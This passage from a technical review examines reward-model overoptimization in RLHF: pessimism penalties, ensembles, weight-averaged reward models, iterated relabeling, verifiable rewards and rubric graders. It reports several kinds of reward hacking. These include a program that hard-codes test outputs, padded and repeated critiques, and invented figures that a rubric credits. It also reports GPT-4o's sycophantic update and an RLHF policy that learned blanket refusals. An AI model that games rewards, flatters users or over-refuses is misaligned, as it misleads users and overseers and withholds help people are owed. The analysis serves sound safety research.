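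That guarantee still holds only on average, so among 100 responses to a prompt, about ten rewards will fall outside their ranges. A developer could cover all 100 at once with 95% probability by allowing each a 0.05% chance of a miss, which takes at least 1,999 held-out examples. Covering a million responses this way takes about 20 million examples. A language model can choose among far more than a million responses, and training shifts its responses away from the distribution that the held-out examples came from.

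In the process-reward experiment, the reward model's training data left out one set of geometry problems. The model's errors centered on zero for familiar kinds of problems but were substantially larger on the geometry set, even with no mismatch between policies. A range calibrated only on the familiar problems would therefore miss the true value more often on the geometry problems.

Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because each new response depends on how the reward model scored earlier ones. Afrin and Shihab extended their bound on best-of-K sampling to such adaptive searches, but only if the errors stay equally well bounded conditional on the search's history. Calibration measured before training does not guarantee this. Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2026 audit by Landesberg of choices among four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. A judge's overall agreement with human labels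 badly overstated how well it chose between answers to the same prompt, because much of the agreement reflected differences between prompts. Policy training depends on these comparisons within a prompt.

The χ² objective needs only the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses, but a sample of responses judged by people can miss rare, large errors. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in 10,000 by 100 points and is otherwise exact. Its root-mean-square error is one point, but a sample of 1,000 responses has about a 90% chance of including none of the overrated responses.

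### Can the reward model represent what people want?

Pessimism penalties estimate only the statistical part of a reward model's error, which comes from having too few labels and shrinks as labels accumulate. The rest is systematic. It arises when labelers share a mistake or when the model cannot represent the true reward, and more data of the same kind will not remove it.

More labels can make an adequate penalty inadequate. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish useful lists from padded ones and overrates padded lists by 0.5 points. For n comparisons between evenly matched responses, a penalty of two standard errors is about 4/√n, which is less than 0.5 once n exceeds 64.

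| Comparisons | Penalty | Systematic error | Does the penalty exceed the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Just equal |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.50 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.50 | No |

The extra labels make the reward model more accurate on average, but they also remove the protection that a large penalty accidentally gave.

Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking as decision-making under a misspecified model, one that no setting of its weights can make exactly right. Simulated experiments on overoptimization usually violate realizability in this way on purpose, by making the gold model larger than the proxies. Pessimistic ensembles still helped in those experiments, so pessimism can help even when realizability fails. But we cannot tell from these results how much worse the violation is with real people, whose preferences may differ from a proxy's in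 ways that a larger network's scores do not.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, isolated the effect of a reward model's capacity. Their true reward was a sharp peak in a ten-dimensional space, and the reward model was a small neural network that received exact rewards instead of human labels. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy moved toward high predicted reward, and the reward model then trained on a buffer of the policy's 50 most recent samples. The policy first approached the peak and then drifted away. This drift was particularly likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward, and larger networks could do substantially better. Because the rewards were exact, labeling noise cannot explain the drift, but the small buffer also limited the data.

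A developer needs an outside measure of quality to find out how much systematic error remains, but that measure has its own errors. Afrin and Shihab propose using two measures whose errors are independent, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge. Let e be the reward model's error and η₁ and η₂ the errors of the two measures, all with mean zero. The apparent errors are e − η₁ and e − η₂, and the average of their product is the variance of e, because the other terms average to zero. If all three errors have a variance of 1, a single measure gives an error variance of 2, but the product gives the correct value of 1. A developer could repeat the measurement as labels accumulate to see which part of the error stops shrinking. The estimate is wrong if the two measures share mistakes, as two similar language models probably would.

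### Do the data contain the answers that training should find?

In theory, pessimism does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well, so its value depends on whether the labeled data include excellent answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's reward models became less well calibrated as scores rose, which the researchers attributed to a shortage of high-scoring data.

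The gap was worst for harmful requests. To explore the models' weaknesses, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to try to elicit harmful answers and to choose the more harmful of two responses. Each conversation therefore continued from the worse answer. Beyond the first turn, the data contained no sophisticated responses to a harmful request, such as explaining why it was harmful or trying to talk the person out of it. The policy could still earn a very good score during training by refusing to answer. Its harmlessness scores rose into the upper tail of the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed within the usual range. The researchers expected such a model to be very hard to provoke but not very helpful.

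A pessimistic learner with a valid penalty would also have refused, because the data covered refusals reasonably well and thoughtful explanations hardly at all. Anthropic partly solved the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response instead of the worst.

Covering the high end also takes more labels per answer, because better responses are harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model predicted people's choices with 74% accuracy on responses mostly from its early models, 70% on responses selected by best-of-n sampling, and 67% on responses from policies already trained with human feedback. With the standard error used above, it takes 16/gap² direct comparisons for the gap between two responses to equal two standard errors. That is 16 comparisons for a gap of one point and 400 for a gap of 0.2. Fewer are needed if the reward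 model can learn the difference from other pairs.

### What changes when developers collect new labels?

When developers can collect new labels, the best response to label may not be the best one to give users. Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 1.0 ± 0.1 and response B has 0.8 ± 0.6. A cautious developer should give users A because its lower bound is higher (0.9 against 0.2). Labeling B is more likely to reveal a better response because its upper bound is higher (1.4 against 1.1). The theory therefore supports optimism when collecting data and pessimism when choosing the last policy before release, since no further labels will correct that policy.

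Anthropic's researchers explored without an uncertainty estimate. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies from scratch. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied, they collected responses from several training snapshots at once.

They then tested whether the new data helped because of its source or only because there was more of it. They trained one 52-billion-parameter policy against a reward model fitted to about 44,000 of the original comparisons. They trained another against a reward model fitted to the same total number, with about 15,000 each from the original set, from best-of-n sampling and from the policies trained in earlier rounds. With identical settings, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Even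 with the new labels, the reward models were not reliable targets, because crowdworkers' preferences still did not match those predicted from the scores as training went on.

Gleave and Irving let a reward model pick 4,096 comparisons for labeling from an existing pool. Picking the most uncertain ones, measured by ensemble disagreement, did no better than picking at random. This kind of exploration relies on the same uncertainty estimate as pessimism, so a weak estimate undermines both. Gleave and Irving caution that active selection might have done better with newly created pairs of summaries than with a fixed pool.

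Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of relabeling in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies had 70 or 160 million. After one round of labels, gold reward collapsed and turned negative once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive at those distances. Gains faded after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues' formula implies a much larger gain, proportional to the number of rounds.

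How the developer carried information between rounds made a large difference:

- **Data.** Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons also avoided the collapse, with no more data than the first round had, so the source of the labels mattered as well as their number.
- **Reward models.** Averaging the scores of all the reward models trained so far did about as well as using only the newest. With the larger proxies, both the average and the worst-case rule improved substantially and came close to the pooled-data result by the fourth round.
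- **Starting policy.** Restarting from the original fine-tuned model each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round could not recover from overoptimization, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds.

Pooled labels came at a cost, since the reward model had to train on a dataset that grew every round.

Relabeling can also fail to correct the reward model. In theory, exploration works because a label on an overrated response lowers its score. If the model can't represent the correction, lowering one score may distort others, and the policy moves on to exploit those. Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining on the policy's own exploitative outputs can then reinforce the errors, because the policy ignores how its outputs will change the next reward model. They derived the reward that a far-sighted policy would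 maximize. In a simplified form, it is the proxy reward plus a correction proportional to

−(proxy reward − true reward) × (squared length of the score's gradient)

where the gradient is taken with respect to the reward model's weights. The correction lowers overrated responses and raises underrated ones, so it differs from pessimism, which never raises a score. Since a developer doesn't know the true reward, Gauthier and colleagues estimate the correction from how much the last retraining changed the response's score. If retraining lowered a score from 2.0 to 1.5, the method subtracts a further amount proportional to 0.5.

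They tested the correction by training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds, with a second, frozen Llama model supplying the preferences. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, a separate language model preferred the corrected policy's answer 242 times and the ordinary policy's 201 times, with 374 ties. A version that used the true preferences to compute the correction won 440 to 256, but outside a simulation a developer would have to buy those preferences from people. The derivation also assumes that the reward model's training has a single best solution, which is not generally true of neural networks.

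### Can a penalty help without satisfying the theorem?

The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the practical methods may work without meeting them. Only errors on the learned policy and on the policy it is compared with add to the shortfall. The penalty therefore has to be large enough, on average, for the responses the learned policy gives and small enough for good alternatives, but it does not have to be right for every possible response.

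A developer can check the first part after training. Suppose the penalized scores put the trained policy one point ahead of the reference policy, which corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. If people compare 400 pairs and prefer the trained policy's answers 60% of the time, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, the policy's real lead is roughly 0.4 points. The penalty was therefore about 0.6 points too small. This check takes hundreds of labels, whereas no number of labels could verify a bound for every response. It applies only to the policy that people judged, so the developer has to repeat it after further training, and it can't reveal mistakes that the judges share.

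Even if a penalty raises the final reward, its uncertainty estimate may not work. Hahami and colleagues point out that a hand-tuned penalty weight may be compensating for a badly calibrated variance. Early stopping could also produce the same gain. A more convincing test would compare methods at their best stopping points, using human judgments or checkable answers, with settings chosen without access to the gold reward. Another control would be to randomly shuffle the penalties among responses to the same prompt. If the shuffled penalties helped as much as the real ones, the benefit would come from restraining optimization in general, not from identifying unreliable scores.

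The PPO experiments of Coste and colleagues meet part of this standard. The pessimistic ensembles did at least as well as the average single reward model at every KL penalty, but the judge was a simulated gold model. Giving both methods the same labeling budget would make the comparison fairer still. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the worst-case rule only approached the performance of a single reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

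## Do AI developers use these defenses?

Some do. The best-documented defense in a released model is weight averaging, which Google DeepMind used on the reward models that trained Gemma 3, a family of open models. Averaging removes some errors, but it is not a pessimistic defense, because it leaves no measure of disagreement that a penalty could use. Developers often publish little about training, so they may use defenses that their technical reports omit. They now also train on checkable answers and written grading criteria, and errors in those can occur without any sign of uncertainty.

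### Averaging the weights of reward models

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) proposed weight averaged reward models as a way to get much of the benefit of an ensemble while running only one model.

1. Take a language model already fine-tuned on good examples, and train a new scoring layer on top of it.
2. Fine-tune several copies on the same comparisons. Each copy sees the data in a different order and uses a slightly different learning rate and dropout setting. The copies can also start from different snapshots of the fine-tuned model.
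3. Average the copies' weights, number by number, into one reward model.

Averaging the weights works here because all the copies start from one pretrained model and stay close together, whereas it does not work for networks trained from scratch. When the weights differ only slightly, the averaged model's score is approximately the average of the copies' scores, so the method approximates the mean rule for ensembles.

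The approximation breaks down for quirks that only some copies learn, which is useful because averaging the weights suppresses these quirks more than averaging the scores does. Suppose one copy in five learns to reward a phrase that appears in a few mislabeled comparisons. It needs a feature that detects the phrase and a weight on that feature. Averaging the five scores keeps 1/5 of the effect. Averaging the weights keeps 1/5 of the detector and 1/5 of the weight on it, so only 1/25 of the effect. If all five copies learn to reward length, both methods keep the whole effect. This calculation assumes a simplified network with unrelated features, but the results of an experiment with 25% of the labels flipped were consistent with it. The averaged model fitted the flipped labels less closely than the ensemble did, and it predicted preferences slightly better on summaries from new policies.

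Ramé and colleagues then trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, using a KL penalty and preference labels from a language model, PaLM-L, instead of humans. As the number of averaged reward models rose from two to six, the summaries' score from a larger reward model peaked higher and fell later. Averaging ten delayed the fall further but did not raise the peak. A policy trained against six averaged models won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against the best single reward model.

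PaLM-L also judged those comparisons, so they cannot reveal errors that the policies learned from PaLM-L's own preferences. The evidence against ordinary ensembles is also limited. Ramé and colleagues tested an ensemble of two members rather than six to save computation. It did worse than two models with averaged weights.

Averaging checkpoints from a single training run takes less compute than averaging models from several runs, but it helps less. In *PIRA*, Xue (2025) averaged three checkpoints from one run and gained only 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points in average accuracy, depending on the starting model. Ramé and colleagues had already found this variant weaker, because early checkpoints are less accurate and late ones are too similar.

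### Why an averaged model cannot be pessimistic

In the earlier ensemble example, a variance penalty could favor response B, whose mean score was 1.20, because the five models disagreed about response A. A weight-averaged model gives A a single score, about 1.48 if the approximation holds. That score would be the same if all five models had scored A at 1.48, so the developer has no variance to subtract, and A ranks above B.

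A developer could keep the separate copies and measure their disagreement, but would then lose the savings in compute. Ramé and colleagues list this as a limitation. They add that simple averaging often does about as well as rules that use uncertainty, as Eisenstein and colleagues found for ensembles.

Like an ensemble, a weight-averaged model keeps the errors that every copy shares, as Ramé and colleagues acknowledge. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested for a similar problem in WARM and two other reward models designed to resist reward hacking. All three scored biased responses above unbiased ones. During PPO training, the share of biased responses rose with all three, and much faster with WARM than with the other two. If the separate copies shared that preference, a penalty on their disagreement would have done little to prevent this.

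### What developers' reports document

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists improved versions of three methods for the reinforcement learning stage: WARM; BOND, which trains a policy to imitate best-of-n sampling; and WARP, which averages the weights of policies. The sources of reward included weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, the results of running code, and exact answers to math problems. Google DeepMind does not describe the improvements or give the number of reward models.

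As published, WARP penalizes KL divergence from a moving average of the policy instead of from the fixed starting model. This limits how fast the policy changes, but the policy can still drift far from the responses that people labeled.

Google DeepMind used a different safeguard for the first Gemma models. *Gemma* (2024) reports that Google DeepMind trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on human preferences and used a separate high-capacity model to compare the policy's answers with those of baseline models. The company used these comparisons to choose training settings and limit reward hacking. A separate judge can help a developer decide when to stop training, although it may make some of the same errors as the reward model.

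Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma 4's post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, apart from a new mode in which the model reasons before answering. The report does not name WARM or any other reward model, so it is unclear whether Google DeepMind kept using WARM.

The table compares the developers' accounts of training for these models and for a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the next part covers.

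| Defense | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several reward models or signals | Reported, with averaged weights | Not mentioned | Reported, with a weight for each signal |
| Penalty for uncertainty | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| KL limit | Not stated directly, though published WARP has one | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Early stopping | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
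| New feedback from people | Human feedback reported, timing not stated | Not mentioned | Reported, as users' ratings |
| Tests or exact answers as rewards | Reported | Not mentioned | Correctness reported as an aim, method not stated |

None of these accounts describes a defense that the developer tried and rejected, so developers may be using defenses that the accounts don't mention. Some older reports are more specific. OpenAI reported using a KL penalty for InstructGPT, and Anthropic and the Llama 2 team reported collecting new comparisons between rounds of training.

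A company's research does not show what it does in its products. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors at ByteDance, describes a method that updates the reward model throughout policy training without new labels. At each step, the method takes the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest, treats them as the winner and loser of a comparison, and retrains part of the reward model on that comparison. It also widens the score differences between responses. On a standard test of instruction following, the method raised the win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. However, if the reward model overrates a response enough to rank it first, the next update treats that error as a correct label and makes the model more confident in it, whereas pessimism would make the model less confident.

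### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models on several reward signals and chooses a weight for each. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

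OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. The model's scores on offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. OpenAI found the problem through two days of monitoring after the release, which included user feedback. It first changed the model's standing instructions and then restored the previous version.

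A penalty for uncertainty would probably not have prevented this. The ratings may have accurately measured what users liked in the moment, which would have left little uncertainty to penalize. The example below, with made-up scores, shows how a change in weights alone can cause this kind of failure.

| | Flattering answer | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| User ratings | 1.0 | 0.0 |
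| Average with 80% weight on the primary signal | −0.60 | 0.24 |
| Average with 40% weight on the primary signal | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Lower of the two signals | −1.0 | 0.0 |

Lowering the primary signal's weight from 80% to 40% makes the flattering answer score higher, even if neither signal is noisy. Taking the lower of the two signals would keep the honest answer ahead, so a worst-case rule across different signals might have helped. Penalizing each signal's uncertainty would not have.

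The worst-case rule could rank a correct answer that users dislike no higher than the flattering answer, because the correct answer might score 1.0 on the primary signal but −1.0 on user ratings. The two signals would also need comparable scales and zero points. The theorem's guarantee would apply only if, for every response, at least one signal did not exceed the response's true value.

OpenAI's remedies rely on other sources of evidence. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over behavior problems even when user trials look good. This approach fits Everitt and colleagues' result that a second source of information can correct a corrupted reward.

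### Tests and exact answers

Developers of major model families made reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards part of their standard training after DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, according to *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026). The reward comes from running a program's tests or comparing a final answer with the correct one, so developers don't need a reward model for these tasks.

Developers who can check any new response immediately don't face the problem that pessimism was designed to solve, because their data are no longer fixed and the policy cannot reach responses whose reward nobody can observe. Of the five conditions for the pessimism theorem, the main one still in doubt is that the training reward comes from the same source as the reward that matters, since passing a test is only a proxy for a program working.

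Suppose a programming task has ten tests, and a program passes them all by storing the ten expected outputs. The program is useless, but it earns the full reward of 1 every time. Because rerunning the tests gives the same result, an uncertainty estimate based on repeated checks is zero.

Suppose the starting model writes such a program once in 1,000 tries and never solves the task properly. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1 writes the useless program 96% of the time. With β = 1, it does so about 0.3% of the time. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of responses would do so at most 1% of the time. So limits on optimization can help where an uncertainty penalty cannot, but they also slow the learning of rare correct solutions.

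A faulty formula can cause the same problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and at first rewarded it for recall, the share of a human critic's points that it also made. The model learned to write far too many critiques, which raised its reward but worsened its benchmark results. If a human critic makes three points, a list of 50 that includes all three has a recall of 100%, although only 6% of the list matches. The researchers switched to a measure that also counts the unmatched points. After longer training, the model exploited this too by repeating identical critiques, so they told the grader to check for repetition. They found each fault by looking at the model's outputs and other measures of quality.

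### Rubrics and model graders

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no exact answer to check. For these, a developer can write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a language model judge which ones a response meets. The reward is the share of criteria met, usually with a weight for each. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that rubric-like criteria appear in the training or data pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, and that developers often document these practices only in part. DeepSeek reports using rubrics and a generative reward model, which writes out its judgment, for tasks that are hard to verify.

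Policies overoptimize against rubric graders as well as reward models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained policies on medical and science questions with one model as the grader and compared its scores with those of a panel of other graders. With the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. Early in training on the medical questions, about 39% of the criteria that the grader newly credited were wrongly credited, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end.

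A stronger grader helped. In one comparison, the policy trained with the weaker grader peaked at a reference score of 0.293 and then declined, while the policy trained with the stronger one reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. Stopping the weaker-grader run at its peak would therefore have recovered most of the difference, but finding that peak would have required the reference panel.

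General benchmarks may not reveal the damage from reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used graders with known biases, such as a preference for responses that praise themselves. The affected policies did worse on tests of the skill they were trained for, but some showed almost no decline on a general test of chat quality.

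The closest equivalent to a pessimistic ensemble would be to give credit for a criterion only if every grader agrees that the response meets it. As with ensembles, this would not remove errors the graders share, and the collapse Rentschler and Roberts saw with four judges suggests that such errors are common. There is no prominent public example of a developer training a released model on the lowest of several graders' scores, but developers publish too little about their graders to rule this out.

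Agreement among graders does not help when the rubric is wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) examines whether generated rubrics favor dishonest answers on questions that the supplied evidence cannot settle. In one case, the evidence contains no figure for the chance that a treatment prevents infection. If a rubric gives a point for stating that figure, every careful grader will credit an invented number.

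Rubric dropout, one proposed defense, omits a random subset of the criteria at each training step so that the policy is never scored on the same rubric twice. If all criteria count equally and each step keeps the same number of them, the average score over many steps equals the score on the full rubric. Inventing a figure therefore raises the score as much on average as before, so any benefit must come from the added variation. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead proposes repairing faulty criteria before training.
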